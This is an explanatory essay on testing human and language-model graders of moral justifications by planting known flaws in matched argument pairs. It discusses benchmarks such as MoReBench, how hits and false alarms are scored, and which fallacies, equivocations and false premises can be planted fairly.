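# Testing Graders of Moral Arguments with Deliberately Planted Flaws

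## What a planted-flaw test of graders is

A planted-flaw test measures how well a grader notices bad reasoning. The tester copies an argument, introduces one known defect into the copy, gives the grader both versions at different points in a longer series, and counts how often the grader catches the defect. The arguments here are moral justifications, meaning the reasons someone offers for a moral conclusion, or verdict. For example, "Doctors may help a dying patient to end her life" is a verdict, and two pages written in its favour are a justification. A good verdict can have a terrible justification. The grader, who scores the quality of the justification, is either a person or a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce and assess prose.

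Teachers and ethics committees have long graded moral arguments. Automated graders are newer, and much of the demand for them comes from research on the moral abilities of language models. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on those abilities from 2020 to 2025. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 33 also asked the models for reasons, which a person or a program then has to judge. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) add that most evaluations compare a model's outputs with human moral attitudes, and far fewer examine whether it can reason from premises to a verdict.

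No published study seems to have run a planted-flaw test on moral justifications with both human and automated graders. The evidence about the method comes mostly from scientific papers, news comments, legal argument and philosophy. The studies of moral reasoning below give direct evidence about how graders currently assess moral justifications, but none is a planted-flaw test.

### The parts of a moral argument

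Here is a justification cut down to three lines.

1. The state ought to forbid any trade that pressures poor people into harming their health.
2. A legal market in kidneys would pressure poor people into harming their health.
3. Therefore the state ought to forbid a legal market in kidneys.

Lines 1 and 2 are premises, the claims that the argument starts from. Line 3 is the conclusion, and because it is a moral one, it is also the verdict. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. This one is valid because nobody can accept lines 1 and 2 and consistently reject line 3. Replacing "kidneys" with "umbrellas" would make line 2 silly, but the argument would still be valid, because validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion.

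An argument is sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. It is much harder to tell whether the kidney argument is sound. Line 2 is a prediction about how people would behave, and evidence could count for or against it. Line 1 is a moral principle that many people would reject because it seems to condemn mining and deep-sea fishing as well as organ sales. Someone who rejects line 1 can accept that the argument is valid but deny that it is sound.

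Real justifications seldom look like this. They run to several hundred words, leave premises unstated, and often offer reasons that favour a verdict without guaranteeing it. Strict validity is then too much to demand, and it is fairer to ask whether the reasons support the verdict as strongly as the writer claims. Even so, most have a few load-bearing premises or steps, without which the conclusion no longer follows. Both premises of the kidney argument are load-bearing.

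### How graders of moral reasoning work now

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025) is the most elaborate example of current practice. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas in which an AI system either advises a person or has to decide for itself. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how well a response reasons about the dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (a critical fault) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each scenario's list. A response is supposed to score 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

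Having people apply 23,000 criteria to dozens of models would be too expensive, so a language model acts as the judge. For each criterion, it reads the response and says whether the response meets it, yes or no. To choose the judge, Chiu and colleagues drew 100 scenarios at random, collected responses from three models, and had two human experts independently decide which criteria each response met. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The team then treated one expert's labels, picked at random, as the correct answers for 7,176 response-criterion pairs and compared candidate judges with them.

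The team scored each judge by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights performance on the "yes" and "no" cases equally. They calculated it separately for each of the three responding models and each of the two roles, and kept the lowest of the five figures. GPT-5 on its high setting scored highest, at 77.46, and cost $156.12. The team chose the much cheaper gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which scored 76.29 and cost $1.91.

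The judge agrees fairly well with philosophers about whether a text contains a given point, but noticing that an argument fails is a different skill, and few of the criteria test for it. In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must choose between pushing on for medical data and turning back for Alex, a climber with early signs of altitude sickness. A response earns 3 points for explaining that turning back could delay a treatment for oxygen shortage, earns 2 for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, and loses points for recommending that the team leave Alex behind. The weights of the 20 criteria, ignoring signs, add up to 51. Two criteria, worth 5 points together, directly concern the link between the reasons and the conclusion. A response that mentioned everything but reached its conclusion by a faulty step would lose about 10 points in 100 if the judge failed it on both,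 and nothing if the judge accepted the response's own account of its reasoning.

Chiu and colleagues did have this link in mind. Their instructions to the experts include, under "Logical Process", the requirement that the conclusion follow from the premises. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a summary for Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, reports that models meet over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice and fewer than half of those about logical process. Its example of a failure, though, is an omission, in which a model considering whether a chess academy's students lean too heavily on an AI tutor raised the worry about learning and then dropped it. Leaving out a consideration is a weakness, but it is different from drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises.

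Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined the benchmark in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* and describe a similar limit, saying that testing for logical fallacies "is beyond the current rubric's method setup". They also found that scores depend heavily on how the criteria are worded. One language model checked 11,450 of the human criteria against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good responses and not just one line of argument, and a second model reviewed the proposed rewrites. This process changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 on the same responses.

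### Why agreement among graders is not enough

The check on MoReBench's judge measures agreement between a model's answers and an expert's, and between one expert's answers and another's. Most evidence in favour of graders has this form, but agreement is evidence only that graders respond to the same feature of a text, whatever that feature may be. Three graders who scored justifications only by how well they read would agree perfectly on a hundred texts. If someone then broke the argument in fifty of those texts but left the prose as polished as before, the graders would still agree perfectly.

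Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Discerning What Matters* about models that imitate human moral judgements. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as those that come from believing that division always makes numbers smaller. The same problem applies to any automated grader when the only evidence that it grades well is that it matches human graders.

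Their own study also measured agreement among people. They recruited 590 people online to compare pairs of answers to moral dilemmas, and on average 72.4% of the raters of a given comparison chose the majority's option. Their numbers imply roughly twelve raters per comparison. With that many, raters choosing at random would reach about 61%, because random choices usually favor one option. A simulation in the study confirmed that 72.4% is above chance, but even 100% agreement would not show that the majority picked the better reasoning.

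Agreement between graders means more when their errors are independent. Graders with different backgrounds may be less likely to share a weakness, but independence is hard to establish, especially among language models that learned from much the same text. To avoid relying on one judge, Zhu and Lazar asked three models from different developers whether criteria were general enough. All three ranked the human-written criteria last, passing between 52% and 70% of them, against 69% to 91% of the criteria written by language models. The result is therefore not a quirk of one judge, but all three may share a taste for the kind of sentence that language models write. Some of the human criteria do look too narrow (one would have a response explain that refusing medication leaves a therapist with an unclear path forward), so Zhu and Lazar may well be right. But the judges' agreement cannot settle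 the question, because nobody has an independent record of which criteria are faulty.

Disagreement, on the other hand, is informative even without such a record, because if two graders contradict each other about whether a step fails, at least one of them is wrong.

### Matched pairs, an answer key and four outcomes

A planted flaw supplies the missing record, because the tester knows the defect is there, having put it there. Suppose the tester changes only line 2 of the kidney argument, to read "In a legal market in kidneys, most of the sellers would be poor." The conclusion no longer follows. Line 1 is about trades that pressure poor people into harming their health, and a trade can have mostly poor sellers without doing that, as the scrap metal trade perhaps does. In a smoothly written 500-word version of the argument, the change takes up a single sentence, which a hurried reader will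 easily correct in their head without noticing.

The original is the clean version, the altered copy is the flawed version, and together they form a matched pair. The tester also writes an answer key, which records where the flaw is, what kind it is (such as a missing link, as here, or a false statement of fact) and why it breaks the argument. For this pair, the tester would record that the flaw is in line 2 and that it breaks the argument because a fact about who sells has replaced the claim about pressure and harm.

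When two texts match in everything but the planted flaw, a difference in the grader's response can be attributed to that flaw. Chiu and colleagues came close to a planted-flaw test when they had six experts write low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning for 30 of their scenarios and ran the judge on the results. They report significantly different scores for the three levels, though according to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, the criteria don't reliably separate medium from high. For the low level, the experts were told to write like an average middle schooler, decide quickly, ignore important considerations and miss the perspectives of many people affected. The resulting texts have several defects at once, so a low score doesn't show which one the judge detected.

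For each text the grader either reports the flaw or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Grader reports a flaw | Grader reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed version | Hit | Miss |
| Clean version | False alarm | Correct pass |

A grader scores a hit only by finding the planted flaw listed in the answer key. A grader who marks down the flawed kidney argument for its cold tone has missed the flaw, even if the score is suitably low.

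The table needs its bottom row because a grader can score hits without being able to tell flawed texts from clean ones. Suppose a tester has 50 matched pairs. A grader who complains of a missing link in every text will score 50 hits and 50 false alarms. A grader with 40 hits and 5 false alarms is far more useful, despite catching fewer flaws. The three graders who care only about polish would pass every text, so they would have no hits and no false alarms, and would be right exactly half the time. A tester can use the hit rate (the share of flawed versions in which the grader detects the planted flaw) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean versions that the grader reports as flawed) to calculate how well a grader tells flawed versions from clean ones.

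### Why the unflawed version is clean and not sound

A sound argument has a true conclusion, so a tester who called the unflawed version of the kidney argument sound would be claiming that the state ought to forbid the sale of kidneys. The test would then be only as good as the tester's moral opinions. It also could not include an unflawed argument for the opposite verdict, because two sound arguments cannot have contradictory conclusions.

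Snoswell and colleagues argue that this problem affects much existing work. They say there is often no single correct moral answer where reasonable people can disagree, but 52 of the 69 papers they reviewed compare a model's judgements with some reference standard. Only 10 examine whether a verdict falls within reasonable bounds. Calling an argument "clean" is a weaker claim, that it has no known defect. Its premises may still be false. It may also contain a natural flaw, one that its author did not intend and nobody has found yet, and a grader who reports that flaw will be counted as raising a false alarm.

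The test still works because people who disagree about a verdict can agree that a step in the argument fails. A supporter and an opponent of kidney markets can both see that "forbid it" does not follow from "most of the sellers would be poor". The opponent may even be more annoyed by the flaw, since it spoils a case she believes in.

Some indirect evidence suggests that graders can judge the quality of a justification separately from its verdict. Chiu and colleagues had five more experts write high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusions in the same 30 scenarios. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance (p = 0.56). However, 30 texts on each side may be too few to detect a modest bias. The scores also came from the automated judge, so the result does not show that people with opposed convictions would agree about a particular flawed step.

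Philosophers would sometimes disagree about whether a step is a flaw. If an argument moves from "this practice is unnatural" to "this practice is wrong", many will call the step a mistake, but someone in the natural-law tradition, which derives moral norms from human nature, may defend a version of it. That disagreement is itself moral, so planting this "flaw" would bring back the problem that requiring a "clean" flaw was meant to avoid. MoReBench's reviewers were told to remove any criterion that rested on claims a substantial portion of moral philosophers reject, and the same rule would work here.

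### What the test leaves out

The test measures whether a grader reports certain defects when they are present and doesn't report them when they are absent. Grading a moral justification well takes more than that. For instance, the clean kidney argument doesn't mention the patients who die waiting for a transplant. This omission doesn't make any of its steps fail, but many readers would think the argument a poor justification because it ignores half the problem. The test counts passing the argument as correct and may count an objection to the omission as a false alarm, depending on how the tester worded the question.

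Weighing considerations seems to be a separate skill, at least in reasoners. Kilov and colleagues had raters judge separately how well an answer weighted the moral features of a case and how well it combined its reasons into a clear conclusion. Three of the six language models, including GPT-4o, beat the human-written answers on weighting. Only Llama 3.3 beat them on conclusions, and it had no advantage on weighting. These ratings are of people and models that write justifications, so they are only indirect evidence about graders, but they give no reason to expect that one measured skill will predict the others.

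The test also doesn't measure whether a grader favors the right conclusion. A grader given two clean arguments, one for forbidding kidney sales and one for allowing them, should pass both. Even if it always prefers the argument for the worse policy, that preference won't change its hit rate or false-alarm rate.

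## Which flaws can be planted in a moral argument

Sensible graders may disagree about whether a shallow, smug or badly organised justification has bad reasoning. A tester can't use these defects, because the answer key has to record each flaw as a matter of fact. A usable planted flaw meets four conditions.

1. The tester can point to it. It sits in a particular sentence, or in the step from one sentence to another, and a line or two is enough to explain what goes wrong there.
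2. It is load-bearing, and the text offers no other route to the verdict.
3. People can recognise it whatever they think of the verdict. Once someone shows them the flaw, supporters and opponents agree that it is one.
4. No charitable reading removes it. A charitable reading is the most reasonable interpretation that the words allow.

Without these conditions, a missed flaw is hard to interpret. A grader who says nothing about a wrong date in an aside may have seen it and thought it too trivial to report. A grader who passes an argument that is fine on one natural reading may reasonably have read it that way.

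Philosophers have collected types of bad argument, called fallacies, since Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry starts from a working definition of a fallacy as "an argument that seems to be better than it really is", which also describes fairly well what a tester wants to write. But philosophers drew up many of their lists to teach students, and several of the best-known fallacies fail one of the four conditions.

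The closest precedent for a list of flaws made for testing comes from law. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of flaw in a simulated lawyer's answers to a US Supreme Court justice, to see whether a language model playing the justice would object. For each flaw they prepared an explanation of the exact error, which people reviewed. Two of the kinds, ignoring the justice's question and misstating it, can occur only in reply to a question, but the other eight could all appear in a moral justification.

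### Formal fallacies

A formal fallacy is a step with an invalid logical form that resembles a valid one. Affirming the consequent is a standard example.

1. If a clinical trial is ethical, its patients have consented to it.
2. The patients in this trial have consented to it.
3. Therefore this trial is ethical.

The form is "if P then Q; Q; therefore P", which looks like the valid form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". In the trial argument, line 1 makes consent necessary for an ethical trial, but the conclusion treats it as sufficient. Patients might consent to a trial so badly designed that it could teach nobody anything and would injure half of them. Both premises could be true of that trial, and most people would still call it unethical. People who believe that consent is all that matters could make the argument valid by replacing line 1 with "If the patients have consented, a trial is ethical",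 but the text doesn't contain that premise.

This flaw is less secure than it looks, because "only if" in ordinary English can also suggest "if". Most children would take "You can go out only if you finish your homework" as a promise that they can go out once they finish. A charitable grader could read line 1 the same way and see no flaw. The tester can prevent this by adding an earlier sentence with a second requirement that the argument never addresses, such as that the risks to patients must be reasonable.

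The philosopher Gerald Massey raised a more theoretical difficulty in 1981. Showing that an argument has an invalid form does not prove the argument invalid, because it may also have a valid form. For example, "If lying is wrong, then lying and cheating are wrong. Lying and cheating are wrong. Therefore lying is wrong" affirms the consequent, but its conclusion follows from the second sentence alone. Hansen (2024), in *Notes to Fallacies*, records that Trudy Govier and Ralph Johnson have questioned how much Massey's point matters for the study of everyday argument. It does matter for an answer key, because the label "affirms the consequent" is not enough to show that anything is wrong with an argument. The key should also describe a situation, like the badly designed trial, in which the premises are true and the conclusion false.

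Another formal fallacy, the quantifier shift, turns on the order of "every" and "some".

1. Everyone has some duty to the sick.
2. Therefore there is some duty to the sick that everyone has.
3. The state ought to enforce any duty to the sick that everyone has.
4. Therefore there is some duty to the sick that the state ought to enforce on everyone.

In logical notation, line 1 is ∀x∃y D(x, y), which means each person x has some duty y. Line 2 is ∃y∀x D(x, y), which means there is one duty y that every person x has. Line 2 implies line 1, but line 1 doesn't imply line 2. If every lock in a town has a key that opens it, it doesn't follow that one key opens every lock. Perhaps nurses have a duty to treat the sick, the rich have a duty to pay for the treatment and neighbours have a duty to visit, with no duty that they all share.

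"Everyone has some duty" can also mean that there is one duty which everyone has. On that reading, line 2 only repeats line 1, and the step contains no flaw. Philosophers call ambiguity of sentence structure amphiboly. The encyclopedia's example is "The police were told to stop drinking on campus after midnight", which leaves unclear whether the police or the students were drinking. The tester has to rule out the single-duty reading of line 1, and listing the different duties of nurses, rich people and neighbours straight after that line would do so.

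A grader may also believe line 2 for other reasons, such as thinking that everyone has a duty not to infect the sick on purpose. The answer key should therefore mark the step from line 1 to line 2 as the flaw and leave open whether line 2 is true. In the clean version, line 1 can read "There is one duty to the sick that everyone has, which is not to infect them on purpose", and the rest of the argument can stay the same.

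### Equivocation

An argument equivocates when it uses a word in two senses but works only if the sense stays the same. In the best-known diagnosis of equivocation in applied ethics, the philosopher Mary Anne Warren argued that the traditional argument against abortion equivocates (*On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, 1973).

1. Killing innocent human beings is wrong.
2. Every fetus is an innocent human being.
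3. Therefore killing a fetus is wrong.

Warren distinguished two senses of "human being". In the genetic sense, a human being is any member of the species. In the moral sense, it is "a full-fledged member of the moral community", a being with full and equal moral rights. She tested the argument by using one sense throughout, checking which premise this weakened, and then doing the same with the other sense.

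| Sense of "human being" | Line 1 | Line 2 | Does line 3 follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral in both lines | Self-evident | Assumes the point at issue | Yes |
| Genetic in both lines | Assumes the point at issue | True | Yes |
| Moral in line 1, genetic in line 2 | Self-evident | True | No |

The argument looks convincing because a reader takes each line in the sense that makes it true, but with those senses, shown in the bottom row, the conclusion doesn't follow. The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro later described the general pattern: if the word has one sense, the premises are false, and if it has the other, they are true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

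Warren then argued that fetuses are not human in the moral sense, because they are not persons. She listed five traits central to being a person: consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, the capacity to communicate, and self-awareness. She wrote that a being with none of the five is certainly not a person. She allowed that a late-term fetus can apparently feel pain, but concluded that it has no more right to life than "a newborn guppy".

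Most of the replies to Warren concern this second part of her paper. One objection, which she called among the most troubling, is that a newborn has hardly more of the five traits than a nine-month fetus, so her view seems to permit infanticide. She answered in a 1982 postscript that newborns are so close to being persons that killing them needs a very strong justification, that other people are usually eager to adopt them, and that after birth the child no longer threatens the mother's life or health. She still held that killing a newborn is not, strictly, murder. Furlan (2022), in *Mary Anne Warren and the Boundaries of the Moral Community*, attacks the foundations of her view, arguing that being a person is less obviously central to having full moral rights than she assumed.

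Someone could accept both objections and still agree that "human being" has two senses. According to Peach, philosophers including Peter Singer, Michael Tooley and Joel Feinberg rely on Warren's distinction between them or a similar one.

A different reply does threaten the diagnosis. John Noonan, the opponent of abortion whom Warren was answering, held that whoever is conceived by human beings is human. Someone who agrees with him can say that "human being" means "member of our species" in both lines, and that it is wrong to kill innocent members of our species. Warren would answer that line 1 then assumes the point at issue and that Noonan gave no argument for it. She may be right, but she would then be objecting to an unsupported premise, not a shift in meaning. The University of Maryland's *Mary Anne Warren*, a teaching outline of her argument, is milder and says only that one premise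 is "questionable" under each fixed meaning.

The traditional argument against abortion is a bad choice for planting, even though it is the textbook case of equivocation. A charitable reading removes the equivocation and leaves a premise that the two sides of the abortion debate disagree about. Warren's test is still the right way to check an equivocation that a tester has written.

1. Anyone who is responsible for a patient's death deserves blame for it.
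2. The night nurse was in charge of the ward, and so was responsible for everything that happened there, including Mr Lund's fatal stroke.
3. Therefore the night nurse deserves blame for Mr Lund's death.

If "responsible" means "at fault" throughout, line 2 fails, because being in charge of a ward doesn't put anyone at fault for a stroke. If it means "in charge" throughout, line 1 fails, because the head of any hospice would deserve blame for every death there. If the meaning shifts between the lines, the conclusion doesn't follow. Readers can agree on all of this whatever they think of the nurse. In the clean version, line 2 can say that the nurse switched off Mr Lund's alarm so that she could sleep, and so was responsible for his death. Some readers may still dispute the planted flaw, because someone brought up on naval tradition, in which a captain answers for whatever happens aboard,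 may defend line 1 in the "in charge" sense. Only a trial with real readers will show how common that reaction is.

### False empirical premises

A moral argument can be valid, rest on a decent principle and still fail because it gets a fact wrong.

1. The state ought to forbid any trade that endangers the health of its sellers.
2. A person who sells one kidney needs dialysis for the rest of her life.
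3. Therefore the state ought to forbid the sale of kidneys.

Line 2 is false, and anyone can check it. People who give up one kidney normally live on the other without dialysis. In the clean version, line 2 can truthfully say that removing a kidney is major surgery with a risk of serious complications.

The earlier claim that a legal market would pressure poor people into harming their health is a prediction. Nobody can look up whether it is true, so a tester who planted it as an error would be scoring graders on their forecasts. Zhang and colleagues sensibly limit their category for factual errors to arguments that rely on a claim that is "inaccurate or directly contradicted by the known facts", and they have no category for uncertain claims.

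The argument must also rely on the false claim. Suppose the dialysis argument opened by saying that surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully in 1974. The true date is 1954, but nothing in the argument depends on it. Ignoring the mistake shows good judgement, if anything, and a grader who reports only that mistake has found nothing wrong with the reasoning.

When an argument depends on a planted false premise, the clean version has a true claim that makes the principle in line 1 apply. A knowledgeable grader may think of that claim and let the flawed argument pass. But replacing "needs dialysis for the rest of her life" with "faces some risk from surgery" goes beyond charitable reading, because no interpretation of the first claim produces the second. The instructions should tell graders to score the justification as written, which depends on a falsehood.

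Facts can also go out of date. Warren's reply about infanticide relied on the observation that many Americans were waiting years to adopt a child, which may or may not still be true. A tester who uses a claim like this should record in the answer key when and where it was true.

An argument can also reason badly from true facts. Zhang and colleagues planted flaws such as generalizing from unrepresentative samples, inferring that one event caused another because they occurred together, and confusing absolute numbers with proportions in comparisons. The last flaw is easy to plant in a moral argument.

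1. A hospital ought to stop taking kidneys from living donors if the operation is more dangerous there than at the hospital nearby.
2. Last year 12 donors had complications at Northfield, and only 4 did at Southfield, the hospital nearby.
3. Therefore Northfield ought to stop taking kidneys from living donors.

If Northfield operated on 600 donors and Southfield on 50, the complication rates were 2% and 8%, and Northfield was the safer hospital. The text has to give these totals somewhere, perhaps a paragraph earlier, because otherwise the grader could only point out that they are missing.

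### Gaps that a reader may fill

Moral arguments often move from a statement of fact straight to a statement about what someone ought to do.

1. People die every week while waiting for a kidney.
2. Therefore the state ought to allow the sale of kidneys.

David Hume complained that writers on morality move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Every such step is invalid by strict standards, yet few people would object to "That child is drowning, so you ought to pull her out." The listener supplies the missing premise, that people ought to save a drowning child when they easily can, because everybody accepts it. Many readers of the kidney argument will likewise supply a premise about the importance of saving lives. Some careful graders will therefore report a gap, while other careful graders will fill it in themselves.

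Leaving out a premise is a flaw when the two sides dispute that premise, because a reader who fills the gap is then writing the argument on the author's behalf. Omitting a premise that both sides would grant without discussion is ordinary good style. In the flaw planted in the previous section, the premise is only that most kidney sellers would be poor. To repair it, a reader has to add that poor sellers would be under pressure, which supporters of a market deny. The flaw is only just usable, because some readers regard poverty itself as a form of pressure. Adding a sentence that concedes many poor sellers would choose freely would make it much safer.

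### Arguments that are sometimes good

Textbooks also list slippery slopes, appeals to authority and appeals to nature as fallacies, though some arguments of each kind are reasonable. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* quotes Douglas Walton's caution that many so-called fallacies are in some instances not incorrect arguments. Walton treated most of the familiar types as argumentation schemes, common patterns of reasoning that create a presumption in favour of a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Each scheme comes with critical questions, and the answers determine whether a particular argument is good.

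The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shortened scheme for an appeal to expert opinion: E is an expert in subject S; E asserts p on the basis of that knowledge; so p. Each premise has a critical question. Is E really an expert in S? Did E assert p in a professional capacity? If both answers are clearly yes, there is a presumption in favor of p. An unclear answer weakens the argument, and a no to either question cancels the presumption.

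The tester can also use the critical questions to build a matched pair, by writing a clean version in which the answer to one question is plainly yes and then changing a few words so that the answer is plainly no.

1. The hospital ought to accept any donors who recover as well as those it accepts now.
2. Dr Haddad, who has studied the recovery of donors for twenty years, is sure that healthy people over sixty recover as well as those it accepts now.
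3. Therefore the hospital ought to accept healthy donors over sixty.

In the flawed version, Dr Haddad has managed the hospital's finances for twenty years. He is just as confident, but his confidence is no longer evidence about recovery. The flaw works because his claim is factual. If line 2 cited a professor of ethics on whether the hospital *ought* to accept older donors, graders would have to decide whether moral experts exist, and philosophers disagree about that.

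It is harder to tell whether a slippery slope argument is flawed. Someone making one opposes a first step on the grounds that it would lead, through further steps, to something bad, and the argument's strength depends on how likely those steps are. Warren considered the claim that legal abortion would erode respect for human life and so lead to unjustified killings of other kinds. She doubted the threat but didn't call the argument a fallacy, and added that if the threat was real, teaching people the relevant moral distinctions would be a better response than restricting abortion.

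The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have argued that the strength of a slippery slope argument depends on the evidence and on how probable the reader thought its conclusion beforehand. Two reasonable graders with different starting beliefs can therefore disagree about the same argument. A tester can avoid this problem by putting the probabilities into the text. If the writer gives each of four steps a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the final outcome is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A writer who then calls that outcome "almost certain", and offers no other route to it, has made a mistake that does not depend on anyone's politics.

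Appeals to nature are less promising as planted flaws. "Hens naturally build nests, and cages prevent it, so cages probably distress hens" is a good argument that uses what is natural as evidence about welfare. An argument that treats what is natural as a moral standard is unsafe to plant, because natural-law thinkers would defend it.

People who favour the same verdict can still disagree about an analogy. Judith Thomson defended abortion by asking readers to imagine that someone has kidnapped them and connected their bloodstream to that of a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. She thought they could refuse, and that a pregnant woman sometimes may too, even if the fetus has a full right to life. Warren also defended abortion, but thought the analogy worked only for pregnancy after rape, because in other cases the woman has some responsibility for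 her situation. To illustrate this, she changed the story so that the kidnapped person had voluntarily joined a society of music lovers who draw lots to decide which of them will save the next violinist. A tester who marked Thomson's analogy as a flaw would be taking Warren's side in an unresolved dispute.

### One sentence, several labels

Names such as "false dilemma" or "appeal to emotion" are a poor way to identify planted flaws in an answer key.

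*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 older datasets into a benchmark of how well language models analyse arguments. In one task, the model must identify which of 13 fallacies a sentence commits. In one example, the writer insists that there must be objective rights and wrongs, and asks how else anyone could say that "torturing babies for fun could ever be right" (presumably meaning "wrong"). The dataset labels this an appeal to emotion. Llama-3.3-70b answered false dilemma, reasoning that the sentence leaves only two options, objective morality or accepting the torture of babies, and ignores views such as relativism. Ajjour and colleagues counted this as an error, explaining that the model focused on the two extreme options and overlooked the appeal to the audience's sympathy.

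Both labels fit, because the sentence plays on the reader's feelings and offers two options where relativists see more. Scoring by whether the label matches therefore treats graders who saw the problem but gave it another name the same as graders who saw nothing wrong.

A charitable reader might find no fallacy in this argument: "If nothing is objectively wrong, then torturing babies for fun is not objectively wrong. Torturing babies for fun is objectively wrong. Therefore, something is objectively wrong." The argument is valid, and some moral philosophers defend it. Relativists reject its second premise, so it is another argument with a disputed moral premise.

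The legal flaws show the same overlap. In Zhang and colleagues' example of confusing sufficient with necessary conditions, a lawyer represents Ms Ames, who is suing her employer over promotions. In the planted answer, the lawyer claims that because Ames belongs to a majority group she "will always face discrimination". One could classify this both as a confusion about what is sufficient for discrimination and as a false statement of fact. The lawyer also exaggerates the effect of a legal rule. The simulated justice attacked the word "always" and then asked whether belonging to a majority group was enough by itself to make a case, and the language model that scored the exchange counted the flaw as caught. If the justice had only attacked "always", it would have been much harder to decide from the label alone whether the justice had caught the flaw.

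According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one piece of reasoning can contain several fallacies, and anyone who alleges a fallacy has to justify the charge. So the answer key's reason why an argument is flawed matters more than the fallacy's name, and a grader who gives that reason in different words has found the flaw. The names are still useful for sorting flaws into kinds and deciding how many of each to use.

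### Disputed moral premises

If testers plant a moral premise because they consider it plainly wrong, the test can measure whether graders agree with them instead of how well graders notice bad reasoning. Warren and Noonan, for example, disagree about whether a seven-month fetus has a right to life. A tester who agreed with Warren would list the premise that it does as an error in the answer key, while a tester who agreed with Noonan would treat the premise as sound and might plant its denial. Suppose two graders reason equally well but take opposite sides on this question. With the first tester's key, the grader who agrees with Warren scores a hit every time and the other never does. With the second tester's key, their scores are reversed, though neither has changed in how well they notice bad reasoning.

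An answer key can't settle such a dispute. Warren expected her opponents to accept the five traits of a person once they thought about it. But if they did not, she wrote, she didn't know what further argument could convince them, and the dispute "could not be settled objectively".

A flaw planted as a recognized fallacy can also turn out to be a disputed premise. An argument begs the question when it assumes what it is supposed to prove. The encyclopedia's example is "Capital punishment requires an act of murdering human beings. So, capital punishment is wrong." Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but not that execution is murder, so the premise assumes the point in dispute. Opponents of the death penalty may reply that execution is murder and that they are stating a fact. Whether they have begged the question depends on what the two sides had already agreed, which a grader can't tell from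 the argument alone.

Another form of the same fallacy is safe to plant. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately invented a speaker who argues that unlimited freedom of speech must always benefit the state, because it is in the community's interest that everyone should be perfectly free to express his sentiments. The premise restates the conclusion, and supporters and opponents of free speech can both see that it gives them no reason to change their minds.

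A tester could plant a premise that almost everyone rejects, such as the claim that cruelty is fine as long as it is entertaining, without favouring either side of a live debate. But almost every grader would catch it, which would show only that the grader shares a nearly universal moral view. Less blatant premises are harder to catch, but more people believe them. To plant one as a flaw, the tester has to decide which moral views are unacceptable, and that is the kind of moral judgement the answer key is supposed to avoid.

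Leaving out disputed premises means the test doesn't measure how well a grader judges whether a principle is plausible, which is a large part of grading moral arguments well. The tester can measure a little of this ability by making an argument contradict its own principle.

1. Nothing can justify removing an organ from a healthy person who will not benefit medically.
2. Therefore the state ought to forbid the sale of kidneys.
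3. Giving a kidney to a stranger saves a life.
4. Therefore the state ought to encourage healthy people to give kidneys to strangers.

A healthy person who gives a kidney to a stranger doesn't benefit medically, so the donation recommended in line 4 is wrong under line 1. The grader can notice this contradiction without deciding whether line 1 is true. If line 1 were changed to "nothing can justify *paying* a healthy person to give up an organ," the contradiction would disappear and both recommendations could stand.

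## Choosing flaws that stand for the errors graders will meet

Suppose a grader catches 45 of 50 planted flaws. If 40 of the 50 were false statements of fact, the result mainly shows that the grader knows some facts. The same grader might have caught only 20 of 50 equivocations. A hit rate predicts how well a grader will do in ordinary work only if the planted flaws resemble the errors that turn up there.

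The tester therefore has to state which population of errors the set stands for. "Errors in moral arguments" is too vague to sample from, but someone could collect texts and look for "errors that the conclusion depends on, in the justifications of 200 to 400 words that current language models write when patients ask about organ donation." Naming the population also limits what the tester can claim, since a hit rate for those errors may not hold for student essays on abortion.

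### Counting natural flaws

The obvious way to learn which errors graders will meet is to draw a random sample of the texts they will grade, have careful readers mark every error in a step the conclusion depends on, and count the errors by kind. Two people should read each text separately, and a third should settle disagreements.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) did something similar with software bugs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collecting real errors from the revision histories of five Java programs. They kept 357 of the 1,179 changes that programmers had marked as bug fixes, discarding 343 because the code wouldn't compile, 399 because no test reproduced the bug, and 80 because they couldn't separate the fix from unrelated changes.

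A collector of natural flaws will lose many cases too, because each one must meet the four conditions for a usable planted flaw. The losses will probably differ by kind of flaw. Charitable readers can fill many gaps in an argument, so a strict collector may discard most missing links but keep nearly all false statements of fact. Publishing the counts of each kind before and after filtering lets others see how far the set differs from the population.

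The count also depends on what the readers notice. Just and colleagues worried that programmers don't report every bug, but cited earlier work that found no relation between a bug's type and its chance of being traceable. We shouldn't expect the same of prose, where a wrong date is easier to spot than a word that changes its meaning between paragraphs. Counts of natural flaws will therefore lean towards the conspicuous ones, which is a separate problem from how many flaws the readers overlook.

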